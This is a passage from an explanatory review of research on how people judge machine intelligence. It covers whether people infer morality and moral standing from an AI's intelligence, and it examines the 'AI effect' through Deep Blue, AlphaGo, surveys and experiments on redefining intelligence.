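Other experiments give better evidence about causes. Mao and colleagues cite work by Waytz and others, who found that people trusted a self-driving vehicle more when it had human-like features. They also cite an older study by Koda and Maes, in which the perceived intelligence of a poker-playing program depended more on how well it played than on its face. Human likeness may therefore raise trust more than it raises perceived intelligence, at least when people can watch the machine perform. Its effects may also fade. A recent attempt to repeat experiments in which people applied social rules to computers found weaker evidence of this with familiar desktop computers.

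Trust in a machine's skill at one task can matter for decisions that have little to do with that skill. People who trusted TransLingo to translate accurately also said they would be more comfortable giving it personal information, with coefficients between 0.36 and 0.57 depending on the subject. But accurate translation is not evidence about who stores the text or reads it later. Participants only stated their willingness and did not disclose anything, and more faithful translations did not reliably increase that willingness.

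### Does a more intelligent machine seem a better one?

Trusting a machine's motives involves a moral judgement, which people may also base on its intelligence. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, tested this in nine studies with 3,895 participants in total. They recorded their predictions and planned analyses before collecting data.

In one study, 331 people in Britain read what experts supposedly thought about AI. One group was told that AI would probably become far more intelligent than any human, and the other that it would never be intelligent in the way people are. Both groups then gave ratings from 1 to 7. For morality, they rated how far AI would support the ethical values and behaviours that humans agree are important.

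| Rating of future AI | Told it won't match humans | Told it will surpass them | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 4.21 | 6.13 | 1.47 |
| Moral | 2.57 | 3.20 | 0.48 |
| Trustworthy | 3.26 | 3.80 | 0.40 |
| Dangerous | 4.05 | 5.08 | 0.70 |

If the ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.48 standard deviations means the average participant in the optimistic group expected AI to be more moral than about 68% of the pessimistic group did. But even those who read about superhuman intelligence thought AI would be less moral than the average person.

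Because Myers and Everett assigned the texts at random, the difference between them caused the change. But the texts differed in tone as well as in their claims about intelligence, and the pessimistic one dismissed chatbots as merely repeating words. Simply liking AI more after reading the optimistic text would not explain the results, because it should also have made AI seem less dangerous, and participants rated it as more dangerous. They apparently expected a more intelligent AI to have better values but also to pose a greater threat, perhaps because it could do more damage if its values turned out to be bad.

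In a study by Myers and Everett, 374 people judged an invented AI system called OmegaAI, which had either identified a promising vaccine or produced biological nonsense. Participants rated the successful version as more moral (by 0.63 standard deviations) and much more trustworthy (by 1.13). In this study they also rated it as slightly less dangerous, though the evidence for that was weak. Myers and Everett acknowledge that finding a vaccine is a good deed as well as a clever one, so the study can't isolate the effect of intelligence.

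They therefore had another 362 people rate OmegaAI, read about a sudden breakthrough and rate it again. Some read that the breakthrough had made it superintelligent, and others read that it had made it "super moral". Those who read that it had become superintelligent expected it to be more moral than before. Those who read that it had become super moral rated it as more intelligent only when comparing it with a human, not on the general scale. This is closer to showing that people infer morality from intelligence, although participants who answer the same questions twice may feel that the researchers expect a different answer the second time.

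Whether the inference is a mistake depends on the orthogonality thesis, a disputed philosophical claim that an agent of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. If the thesis is true, people should not infer what a machine wants from how intelligent it is. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong illustrates this by asking how good a chess computer would have to become before it started to feed the hungry. Zador and LeCun used a similar idea to argue that intelligent machines need not want to dominate, and by the same reasoning, their intelligence gives little reason to expect them to be kind.

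Other philosophers see a closer connection between intelligence and goodness. Socrates held that nobody does wrong knowingly. If there are moral facts, a more intelligent machine may be better at discovering them. Some philosophers also think that anyone who grasps a moral reason is motivated to act on it. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis doubt this, because a machine could fully understand what people consider wrong and still have no reason to care.

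More capable AI models tend to agree better with human moral intuitions. Myers and Everett attribute this largely to the deliberate work that companies put into training and testing them, not to the models' intelligence. People who expect a more intelligent model to behave better may often be right, but for a reason that wouldn't apply to a powerful model released without that work.

People don't seem to infer virtue from intelligence when technology has increased a person's abilities. Myers and Everett cite a study by Koverola and colleagues in which people associated superhuman intelligence produced by brain technology with immorality. Participants may have disapproved of the enhancement itself, but the result makes it harder to claim that people always see intelligence as a sign of virtue.

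### Intelligence, consciousness and moral standing

Expecting a machine to behave well is different from thinking that it deserves to be treated well. Something has moral standing if its interests matter morally for their own sake, so that people can wrong it. Few people doubt that a newborn baby has moral standing, because it can feel pain, even though it can do little of what an intelligence test measures. Hardly anyone worries about switching off a chess program, although it plays better than any human. Whether something is conscious, meaning able to have experiences, is a further question that its skill at solving problems does not settle.

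Many philosophers think that a being must be able to feel to have moral standing, while others think that strong desires might be enough, even without any experience. Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that a being can be a moral agent, meaning it can act rightly or wrongly, without being conscious. It would need, among other things, to be able to act, have moral concepts and respond to moral reasons. If Semler is right, a machine could be responsible for what it does to people without having any experiences.

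Intelligence may nevertheless make a machine look as if it had moral standing. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, deliberately sets aside which systems really have it and describes five traits that make them look like candidates: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to deal with a complex environment, the ability to learn and grow, and general intelligence. Shiller scores each trait from 1 to 3 and combines the scores like this:

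degree of mindedness = (sum of the five scores)² ÷ 225

A system with the lowest score on everything gets 25 ÷ 225, or 11%. One with the highest score for intelligence alone gets 49 ÷ 225, or 22%, while one that scores lowest on intelligence and highest on the other four gets 169 ÷ 225, or 75%. On this scale, intelligence adds little without goals or a personality. Shiller chose the formula to estimate how many such systems there may be, and didn't base it on measurements of how people judge them. But Shiller expects intelligence to influence the public, since people tend to see more intelligent animals as having a higher moral status.

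In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) give experimental evidence that people conflate some of these questions. They studied autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself, and sentience, the capacity to sense and feel. They first asked 100 American adults which capacities belong to sentience. The answers centred on feelings but also included free will and human-like intelligence, so some of the confusion may come from the word "sentience" itself.

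The researchers then described an invented assistant called Corion, which could do calculations, solve problems, search for information and summarise it. In one experiment with 254 people, half read that Corion acted independently and had decided by itself to stop doing maths and read about the wind. The other half read that it couldn't even turn itself on. The first group rated Corion's sentience about 30 points higher on a 100-point scale (1.30 standard deviations) and agreed more strongly that AI deserves decent treatment (0.44 standard deviations).

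In another experiment, with 256 people, describing Corion as able to feel raised its perceived autonomy by about 37 points, or 1.64 standard deviations. The description had a smaller effect on whether participants thought AI deserves decent treatment (0.24 standard deviations), which could have been due to chance, though they became somewhat more willing to apply ideas of fairness to AI.

Part of this spillover is reasonable. The independent Corion had turned itself on when a cool breeze lowered the room's temperature, so a reader could sensibly conclude that it had sensed the change. One of the sentience questions was whether Corion could perceive with its senses. But others were about experiences such as pain, and nothing in the description of an independent assistant implied that it could suffer.

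All these descriptions gave Corion the same ability to calculate and solve problems, so the experiments show that people don't judge a machine's mind only by the tasks it can perform. They didn't test whether greater intelligence alone makes people more concerned about a machine's welfare. In two larger experiments, Pauketat and colleagues varied autonomy and sentience together. Across all four experiments, with 2,702 participants in total, describing Corion as sentient did more to increase moral concern for AI, while describing it as autonomous did more to make AI seem threatening.

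## Do people stop counting an ability as intelligence once machines have it?

The AI effect is the claimed tendency to assume that a task takes intelligence as long as machines fail at it, and to decide that it doesn't once a machine succeeds. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), which defines the effect this way, calls it the counterpart of the ELIZA effect, in which human-like behaviour can lead people to credit a machine with more than it has.

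Chess is the standard example. Claude Shannon, a founder of information theory, wrote in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) that people generally thought skilful chess required thinking. He said a machine that played well would force them either to admit that thinking could be mechanised or to narrow their concept of thinking. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, and the usual story is that people narrowed their concept of thinking.

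That story combines four claims about what people do when a machine acquires an ability:

- they stop calling the technology "AI";
- they deny that the machine is intelligent;
- they value the ability less in humans;
- they give more weight to other abilities.

A chess fan might call Deep Blue AI, deny that it is intelligent, and admire Kasparov as much as ever. Evidence for one of these claims is therefore not evidence for the others.

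### Where the sayings come from

Most accounts of the AI effect rest on a few sayings, which people often misquote or attribute on weak evidence. *Quote* (O'Toole, 2024), a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, gives the earliest source found for each.

| Saying | Credited to | Earliest source found |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a name for problems we can't yet solve properly by computer | Bertram Raphael | Donald Michie, 1971 |
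| Whenever a computer did something new, critics said "but that's not thinking" | Pamela McCorduck | McCorduck, 1979 |
| "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet" | Larry Tesler | Douglas Hofstadter, 1979 |
| "If it works, it isn't AI" | Anonymous, later Edward Feigenbaum | 1984 |
| "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore" | John McCarthy | Bertrand Meyer, October 2011 |
| "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet" | Larry Tesler | Garry Kasparov, 2017 |

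Meyer credited the line to McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", only after McCarthy died in October 2011. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi repeated it a few months later in Communications of the ACM, and three well-known books on AI cite Vardi for it. McCarthy may have said it in conversation, but O'Toole had found no record of it from McCarthy's lifetime.

Tesler, a computer scientist, objected to the version of his remark that made him famous, which is about which technologies people call AI. In *CV*, a page on his own website, he says his actual words, in about 1970, were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", which is about what people count as intelligence. He was thinking of people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, and who must therefore find another name for whatever a machine or an animal can do.

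The other sayings also make different claims. Raphael was describing what his field works on, and researchers naturally move on from problems they have solved without changing their minds about intelligence. McCorduck, a historian of AI, was writing about critics who denied that machines think. *Why We Keep Moving the Goalposts on Artificial Intelligence* (Gustafson, Goldberg and Gustafson, 2024) quotes a 2002 remark by the roboticist Rodney Brooks: "Every time we figure out a piece of [AI], it stops being magical". For Brooks, people stop admiring something when they understand how it works, which may be well before or well after it succeeds.

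All these sayings come from people who worked in AI or wrote its history, and who had some reason to feel that others undervalued the field. The sayings are good evidence that researchers had this complaint by the 1970s, but much weaker evidence that the critics had changed their criteria. A critic who said "that's not thinking" about a checkers program may never have believed that checkers required much thought. McCorduck, however, wrote in a later piece for the website Edge that people had argued over whether machines think until some time in the 1980s, when the answer became "Of course".

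### Chess before and after Deep Blue

To find a change of criterion, we need statements by the same person from before and after the machine's success. Hofstadter provides the best-known pair. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the book that also made Tesler's saying famous, he asked whether any chess program could ever beat everyone. In his answer, which Davis quotes in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter expected that only a generally intelligent program could do it, and that such a program might refuse a game because it would rather talk about poetry.

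Deep Blue won the opening game of its first match against Kasparov on 10 February 1996. "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't," Hofstadter said in an article printed by The Spokesman-Review. He was talking about this match, which Kasparov went on to win 4–2, though people often connect the remark with the 1997 match. He added that Kasparov was still a deep thinker, and that a program could do without deep thought much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

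By 1996, Hofstadter no longer believed that winning at chess was a sign of general intelligence, but he still wanted general intelligence from a machine, as he had in 1979. He did not think less of people who played chess well. His case supports the claim that people deny that a machine with an ability is intelligent, but counts against the claim that they value the ability less in humans.

Others reacted to the same game in the opposite way. Kasparov wrote that Deep Blue had sacrificed a pawn in "a wonderful and extremely human move", and he titled his essay *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence* (Kasparov, 1996). TIME magazine called the game "species-defining".

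When Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997, opinion was again divided. Vardi, who had travelled to New York to watch, remembers that many people considered it a triumph for AI. Westword, a Denver weekly, called the machine "a glorified washer-dryer". In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that many people were rushing to assure the public that Deep Blue was not intelligent. He agreed with them, but because it could do nothing except play chess. It couldn't pick up a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won. He rejected the more common argument that a machine that searches blindly through millions of moves can't be intelligent, and concluded that Deep Blue was "a little bit" intelligent.

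This record shows that some people dismissed Deep Blue, but not how many, because writers who believe in the AI effect tend to quote the dismissals and leave out Kasparov and TIME. Except for Hofstadter, hardly any of the people they quote had said beforehand what a win at chess would prove.

### Why Deep Blue disappointed McCarthy

John McCarthy reportedly complained that people stop calling something AI as soon as it works, a tendency known as the AI effect. But he was himself unimpressed when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, which makes him an awkward source to cite for the effect. He explained his reaction in *AI as Sport*, a book review published in *Science* a month after the match.

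The Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed to study heredity. McCarthy thought chess programmers had behaved like geneticists who spent the century breeding flies for racing. Such geneticists would have learned something, he wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". Deep Blue evaluated about 200 million positions per second. It needed many millions of times as much computing as a human player, which McCarthy took as a measure of how little researchers understood about intelligence.

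He named three things that human players do and that tournament programs had given up or never had:

- People consider only the promising moves. Early programs did this too, but they sometimes discarded good moves, and from about 1969 programmers relied on computing power to examine every move instead.
- People who have seen that a move is bad in one position don't work it out afresh in a similar one. An early Soviet program had a version of this ability. Later programs rejected the same moves millions of times.
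- People divide a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, analyse each separately and then consider how they interact.

To show why dividing a position into parts matters, McCarthy imagined chess on a board 8 squares deep and 32 wide. He thought people would play almost as well as on a normal board, but the programs of 1997 could not search deeply enough to play well. He proposed tournaments that severely limited each program's computing power, for example to one second per move on a standard machine, so that programmers would have to find such mechanisms again.

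McCarthy still thought that playing chess well with little computation takes intelligence, and that IBM had won in a different way. In 1989, eight years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, he was already complaining that chess programming had become more like a sport than a science, so he didn't invent his criterion to belittle Deep Blue.

### Go and AlphaGo

McCarthy's review also discusses Go, a board game in which players surround territory with black and white stones. A chess position has about 40 possible moves and a Go position up to 361, so a program can't examine them all. Go programs were weak in 1997, and McCarthy blamed this on their inability to divide the board into parts, a step he considered "absolutely necessary" for the game.

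In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. It had learned which moves were worth examining by training on human games and playing against itself. It therefore did the first thing on McCarthy's list, although nobody had programmed it to divide the board as people do. If people had denied that Deep Blue was intelligent only because it examined so many moves, they should have given AlphaGo more credit.

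The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, then both at Stanford, remember a cooler reception. Interviewed for *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023), Santoro says that people who discussed AlphaGo's victories often seemed defensive and turned to what AI couldn't yet do. Monin recalls hearing after each advance that it wasn't real intelligence, "just mimicry and pattern matching". If they are right, people first objected that Deep Blue calculated too much, then that AlphaGo and its successors imitated. That would look like people searching for a reason to deny that machines are intelligent. But these are the memories of two researchers who went on to study this kind of defensiveness, and different people may have raised the two objections.

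The Scientific American article *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) argues that chess became less important in discussions of intelligence after Deep Blue won. It also argues that people came to demand artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning human-like competence across many fields, because machines kept passing narrower tests. The physicist Mark Gubrud introduced the term in 1997, but the demand for breadth is older. Hofstadter made it in 1979, when no program could seriously challenge a chess grandmaster.

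### Losing the label "AI"

The best evidence that successful technologies stop being called "artificial intelligence" concerns companies and researchers. In 1997, an FAQ on IBM's website said that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence. Korf (1997), in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, objected that its main method, a search through possible moves guided by a formula for judging positions, came straight out of AI research. IBM seemed to be using "artificial intelligence" to mean the simulation of human thought, which Deep Blue didn't attempt.

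Richard Korf, an AI researcher, thought the label "AI" had become an embarrassment. From about 1960 on, researchers had almost continuously promised a program that would beat the world chess champion within ten years. IBM instead gave some of the credit for Deep Blue to "expert systems", a branch of AI with a better reputation, although the component it meant was just a table of opening moves. Korf also described how successful branches leave AI, so that the field is left with its failures and its newest ideas. Specialists in computer vision, speech and planning had founded their own conferences and journals and no longer called themselves AI researchers.

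People can stop calling a technology AI without changing their minds about intelligence. *AI Evaluation* (2014) observes that researchers often stop treating a task as an AI problem once someone has solved it without full-fledged intelligence. Ordinary usage can also change because a specific name is more useful. *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that as machines became good at recognising faces, people increasingly called the technology "facial recognition". The statistician Cosma Shalizi's notebook entry *Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of phones that plan complicated routes. Planning was once a topic in AI, but it became "just part of computing", and nobody thinks the phone has a mind.

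A poll by XandY, an American research firm, suggests that much of the public agrees about the phone. The firm surveyed 1,527 US adults from 18 to 21 November 2023, and Gustafson and colleagues report how many considered each technology AI.

| Technology | Considered it AI |
|---|---|
| Chatbots | 61% |
| Virtual assistants | 60% |
| Humanoid robots that can converse | 58% |
| Spelling and grammar checkers | 39% |
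| Language translation tools | 38% |
| Navigation apps | 31% |

The firm matched its sample to the US population on age, income, race, gender and party, and reports a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. Gustafson and colleagues interpret the figures as an example of the AI effect, in which people stop calling a technology AI once it becomes commonplace. But the poll asked each question only once, and most Americans may never have thought of navigation apps as AI. To show that they stopped, a survey would have had to ask the same question when satellite navigation was new and again later.

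The figures don't fit the explanation very well either. Respondents were slightly less likely to call a humanoid robot that can hold a conversation AI than to call a virtual assistant AI. Hardly anyone owns such a robot, while virtual assistants are on everyone's phone, so if people withheld the label from whatever is commonplace, they should have applied it to the robots much more often. The three technologies that most people called AI all talk with their users and the other three don't, so respondents may have been using conversation as a cue.

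Technologies can also regain the label "AI". The linguist Emily Bender (2026) lists chess and Go programs, machine translation, automatic transcription, recommendation systems and photo matching among the things now called AI, a usage she objects to and regards as part of the marketing. In 1997 a company had reason to think the term would put customers off, but many companies now think it attracts them. Use of the label seems to depend at least as much on the term's reputation as on what machines can do.

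### Denying that the machine is intelligent

Many people deny that successful machines are intelligent. After IBM's Watson beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the philosopher John Searle said that IBM had invented "an ingenious program, not a computer that can think", according to Communications of the ACM. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that we should marvel at how much machines accomplish "without any genuine intelligence". Most researchers surveyed by Højer and colleagues did not call language-model systems intelligent either.

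The AI effect, however, is the claim that people change their view of an ability once machines have it. Searle's response to Watson doesn't show such a change, because he had argued since 1980 that no computer could understand anything merely by running a program, and he would have said the same about Watson before it won. The survey can't show a change either, because the researchers answered it only once.

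The Scientific American article includes a thought experiment from the writer's friend, who says that if we could take today's AI back to 1995, most people would call its intelligence human-like, or even superhuman. This is a plausible guess about first impressions. But some of ELIZA's users were impressed within minutes in 1966, and people who have used chatbots for years know far more about how they go wrong. For a fair comparison, the people of 1995 would need several months with the system. If they still called it intelligent and people today did not, that would suggest that people's criterion for intelligence had changed, not just their amount of experience.

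### Valuing the ability less in humans

Arithmetic is the clearest example of a human ability that came to count for less as a sign of intelligence after machines acquired it. The psychologist Louis Thurstone included numerical calculation in his 1938 tests of "primary mental abilities", but its place in intelligence tests later declined. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) cites Sternberg, who followed the psychologist John Horn in connecting this decline with the rise of calculating machines. The paper argues that this happened because people reserve the word "intelligence" for what is exceptional, and quick, accurate calculation stopped being exceptional when anyone could do it with a calculator.

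On that account, what matters is that a machine lets everybody do something, rather than that the machine can do it. Chess is a useful comparison because people still go to some trouble to find out which human plays best. Kasparov pointed out in 2018 that a phone app could be stronger than Deep Blue, yet Magnus Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana had just played for the world championship, and neither was allowed to use one. Kasparov also thought that chess remained useful as a laboratory for studying thought.

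Art provides some evidence that the arrival of machines can instead raise people's opinion of a human ability. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* reports that people valued pictures less when they were labelled as AI-made, even if they couldn't tell them from human work, and that this bias can make human artists seem more creative.

Kim and McGill, in *AI-induced dehumanization*, found that when virtual assistants or robots showed social and emotional skills, people attributed a more human-like mind to them, and then saw actual people, particularly employees, as less human. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing that a machine's abilities can lower people's view of humans, but it concerns how people see workers as a whole rather than how much they value a particular ability.

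### What reading about AI does to ideas of being human

In their own research, published in 2023, Santoro and Monin tested two of the four claims at once. They borrowed the name "AI effect" for their result, although they asked what makes someone human, not what makes something intelligent. Their five studies had 5,111 participants in total.

The researchers first drew up a list of 20 human attributes. AI arguably shared ten of them, such as using logic, using language, remembering things and recognising faces. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral, feeling love and having a personality. Two hundred people rated how capable humans and AI were of each. They rated humans higher on all 20, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

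In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article on either "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential various attributes were to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential. Further experiments tested whether any article that made something non-human seem human-like would have the same effect, and whether participants were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In the last experiment, merely mentioning advances in AI produced the effect.

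Santoro and Monin had also predicted that readers would play down the attributes humans share with AI, but readers didn't. Santoro told Simmons that people "didn't say logic is less central to human nature". The experiments therefore support the claim that people give more weight to other abilities, but not the claim that they value the shared ones less. The failure to find a drop is worth taking seriously because the researchers were looking for one and had large samples. Still, "essential to being human" isn't quite the same as valuable. Someone can think logic is essential to being human and yet be less impressed than before by a colleague who is good at it.

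In a summary of their work for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Santoro and Monin say that their participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known. The researchers wonder whether people who use such tools every day still react in this way. Several items on the distinctive list, including humour and personality, also seem less distinctively human now that chatbots tell jokes and have recognisable manners. A researcher could give the same list to new participants and see whether people still give extra importance to the attributes that machines now appear to share.

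People also seem to act on such preferences. According to Esade's *The invisible shift*, research by the psychologist Adam Waytz found that graduating science and engineering students who read about AI taking jobs were more likely to stress their creativity on their résumés. An experiment with professional graphic designers had similar results. People who felt threatened by automation emphasised creativity even over social skills, although Monin thinks employers will increasingly look for social skills. But people put on their résumés what they think will get them a job, which may differ from what they admire.

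### Art critics and a sculpture

*Moving the Goal Posts*, a preprint, examines whether AI-made art changes the standards people use to judge human-made art. It compares criteria that can apply to AI's work with criteria that can't. A picture's use of colour presumably belongs to the first group, and the artist's life story to the second.

The researchers first looked at discussions in Reddit art forums and critical reviews on Artnet. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, writers put more weight than before on criteria that don't apply to AI, relative to those that do. These judgements were made outside an experiment, both before and after the release. But several popular image generators had appeared a few months before ChatGPT, and different people may have been writing before and after its release. The comparison therefore can't show that any individual critic changed standards, or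 that ChatGPT was the reason.

A preregistered online experiment deals with some of these problems. Some participants judged an AI-made sculpture and then a human-made one, while others judged only human-made sculptures. Those who had seen the AI's work first gave more importance to criteria that apply less to AI when they judged the human's. This could still be an ordinary contrast effect, because someone who has just looked at a sculpture without a human maker will naturally notice the maker of the next one. A third group that first judged another object without a human maker, such as driftwood, would show whether AI has any special effect.

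The forum study compares the two kinds of criteria with each other, so when the balance shifts towards one, we can't tell whether people gave it more weight or gave the other less. The result fits the claim that people give more weight to things other than the abilities they share with machines, but they may or may not also value those shared abilities less. The study is also about what makes art good, which is a rather different question from what makes a machine intelligent.

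### A study that could settle the matter

Hofstadter's two statements about chess are persuasive because he made the first one 17 years before the machine succeeded. A researcher could collect similar pairs of statements from a few thousand people by asking them about abilities that machines don't have yet, then asking them again after a machine acquires one. Each of the four claims would need its own question.

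| Claim | Question to ask before and after |
|---|---|
| People drop the label | Would you call a system that can do this "AI"? |
| They deny the machine is intelligent | Would a machine that can do this be intelligent? |
| They value the ability less in humans | How much do you admire a person who is good at this? |
| They give more weight to other abilities | How important is each of these other abilities to being intelligent? |

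The study would also need to ask about abilities that machines still lacked in the second round, because opinions change for many reasons. Suppose 70% of participants initially say that a machine able to run a small school would be intelligent, and only 50% say so after a machine has run one. If the figure for an ability that machines still lack falls from 70% to 65% over the same years, the machine's success accounts for about 15 points of the 20-point drop.

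Waiting for machines to succeed is slow, and nobody knows which abilities to list. A quicker version could use an ability that machines already have but few people have heard about, such as changing strangers' opinions more effectively than champion debaters. Participants would say what they would conclude if a machine did this, and a random half would then learn that one had. People who stated a criterion ten minutes ago may stick to it to look consistent, so the experimenter could leave several weeks between the two sessions, and ask a separate group the question only after telling them the news.

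## Why would people withdraw the word "intelligent", and when are they right to?

After Deep Blue's first win against Garry Kasparov, Douglas Hofstadter no longer regarded winning at chess as a sign of general intelligence. He may have learned something about chess, or been reluctant to give a machine credit. Psychologists can study why people withdraw the word "intelligent", but their findings can't show whether people are right to do so, because someone with a poor motive can still be right.

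### Finding out how it works

Alan Turing wrote the report *Intelligent Machinery* for Britain's National Physical Laboratory in 1948. In its last section, "Intelligence as an emotional concept", he argued that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict what it does, we feel little temptation to call it intelligent. Two people may therefore disagree about the same machine because one of them has found out its rules.

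Turing also described a chess experiment and had tried a less tidy version of it himself. A weak player faces an unseen opponent, who is either another weak player or someone following written rules step by step. The first player may find it hard to tell which. But the person following the rules knows that every move comes from a list of instructions, and presumably sees nothing clever in the moves.

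In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a survey he finished in 1960, Marvin Minsky similarly took "intelligence" to mean little more than the performances that people respect but don't understand. He compared it to depth in mathematics, where a proof tends to look trivial once someone really understands it. But a proof that looks trivial afterwards may have taken years to find, so how easy something seems once explained is poor evidence of how much ability it took.

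### Protecting what is special about people

According to social identity theory, which the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s, people get part of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to. If a rival group catches up in one area, members can protect their own group's standing by caring more about a different area. For example, a school that loses its lead in exam results may start to emphasise its orchestra.

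With AI, the group is humanity and the rival is a machine. Santoro and Monin's participants reacted much like the school. After reading about AI, they considered love, humour and morality more essential to being human. A chess fan who feels threatened by Deep Blue might decide that imagination is what really matters.

### Moving into other fields

Pamela McCorduck and Richard Korf both described how useful programs stop being counted as AI and become part of the fields in which people use them. People can make this shift without changing their minds about intelligence. For example, a bank that buys a program to spot stolen cards names it after its purpose, fraud detection.

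Whether researchers call their work "AI" also depends on funding. According to Emily Bender's *Artificial Intelligence*, funders in the United States cut back after a critical report in 1966, and those in Britain did so after another in 1973, because researchers had promised more than they delivered. During these "AI winters", work on particular problems such as speech and planning continued, often without the name "AI". Researchers dropped the label because the field had disappointed people. The AI effect can't explain this, because it is supposed to happen after a success.

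### Tying intelligence to self-awareness

To explain why people withdraw the word "intelligent", *The AI effect today* (Krašovec, 2025) draws on the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's theory that awareness is a simplified model the brain makes of its own attention. People experience only this awareness, not the physical processes behind their thinking, so they find it hard to imagine intelligence without awareness.

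People also treat all sorts of things as aware, including toys and characters in books. This is harmless with a puppet, because the audience knows that it has no mind. According to Krašovec, ELIZA's users could play along for the same reason. A machine that really is intelligent causes a conflict. If intelligence requires self-awareness, calling the machine intelligent implies that it is self-aware, and people are sure that it isn't. They could resolve the conflict by accepting that a machine can be intelligent without being self-aware, but Krašovec thinks they usually deny that it is intelligent.

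His main example is Go. Before 2016, many people thought that playing it well required creative intuition. After AlphaGo's victory, the writer James Bridle classed Go, like chess, as a narrow puzzle, and the researcher Kate Crawford attributed the program's surprising moves to "statistical analysis at scale". Meredith Broussard, another critic of AI, wrote that AlphaGo was not intelligent because it had no consciousness.

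Of these three remarks, only Broussard's clearly links intelligence to awareness. Krašovec also doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, because the people who spoke of intuition before 2016 are not the people he quotes afterwards. He defines intelligence as the ability to make effective, autonomous decisions based on sensing one's surroundings, and argues that AlphaGo meets this definition, counting the data it learned from as its surroundings. A critic who uses a different definition may disagree without being in denial.

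### Which explanations have researchers tested?

The explanations are compatible. An engineer could learn how AlphaGo works, feel relieved that it isn't much like a person, and classify it as "game software". But the explanations make different predictions, so experiments could show how much each contributes.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Understanding removes the mystery | People who learn how a machine works rate it as less intelligent, even though its results are the same |
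| People protect human distinctiveness | The reaction is stronger in people who feel threatened or who identify strongly with humanity |
| Programs move into other fields | Specialists stop saying "AI" but don't change their opinion of what the programs can do |
| People tie intelligence to self-awareness | Those who make this link most strongly are the most likely to deny that machines are intelligent |

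The explanation based on human distinctiveness has the best experimental support, which comes from Santoro and Monin. Their results show that reading about AI changes what people consider essential to being human, but not that it makes them withdraw the word "intelligent" from anything.

Among the experiments described so far, the one with the Reddit assistant comes closest to testing Turing's idea. Adding a short explanation did not change perceived intelligence, but it explained a particular output rather than how the assistant worked. A better experiment would show everyone the same game of Go and tell only half of them how the program chose its moves. The wording would need care, because "it has learned from millions of games" and "it just does statistics" describe the same program but could lead to different ratings.

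The evidence that programs stop being called "AI" when they move into other fields is historical, so it can't show whether specialists stopped using the name more because of success or because of its bad reputation.

Krašovec reports no experiment, and existing results are mixed. Most of the researchers Højer and colleagues surveyed did not consider consciousness relevant to intelligence, although people may intuitively link the two even if they would reject the link on a questionnaire. People do link some mental capacities, since participants who read that the assistant Corion could feel also thought it more autonomous. But Reddit users rated their assistant fairly high on intelligence while finding it not very humanlike, so they apparently didn't think it had to be humanlike to be intelligent.

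### When a test turns out to be weak

A student gets full marks in an exam, and his teacher then discovers that he saw the questions the night before. His answers are still correct, but she withdraws her praise because she has found a cause for his success that doesn't involve knowing the subject, not because she is prejudiced against him. Rapaport (2026) notes in *Has AI Succeeded?* that Turing compared his test to an oral examination, which can reveal whether someone understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

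The same thing can happen with a machine, as the rule for updating odds shows. Suppose an observer gives a new system a 20% chance of having general intelligence, or odds of 1 to 4. She thinks it would have a 50% chance of reaching master level at chess if it had general intelligence, but only a 1% chance if it did not. Success is therefore 50 times as likely if the system has general intelligence, so when it succeeds, her odds rise to 50 to 4, or about 93%.

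She then learns that a program can reach master level by searching through possible moves, without any general intelligence, so she raises the second figure to 50% as well. The ratio is now 1, so the success leaves the probability at 20%.

She followed the same rule when she said 93% last week and 20% this week. She changed only her estimate of what machines without general intelligence can do, so she didn't move the goalposts, though someone who heard both numbers might accuse her of it. Chess, which she used as a test, turned out to be a weak one for machines.

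Her revision doesn't justify everything people say after such a discovery. It only takes her back to 20%, so to conclude that the system lacks general intelligence she would need further evidence, such as Drew McDermott's observation that Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess. She also has no reason to think less of human players. Nobody can search as Deep Blue did, so a person who plays well must be doing something else, and she may learn as much about people from their chess as she did before.

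A more careful observer would have allowed from the start that the test might be weak. Suppose she had given a 10% chance that search is enough. The probability that a system without general intelligence would succeed is then 10% × 50% + 90% × 1% = 5.9%.

| What she believes about search before the result | Chance of success without general intelligence | Probability of general intelligence after a success |
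|---|---|---|
| It is not enough | 1% | 93% |
| There is a 10% chance that it is enough | 5.9% | 68% |
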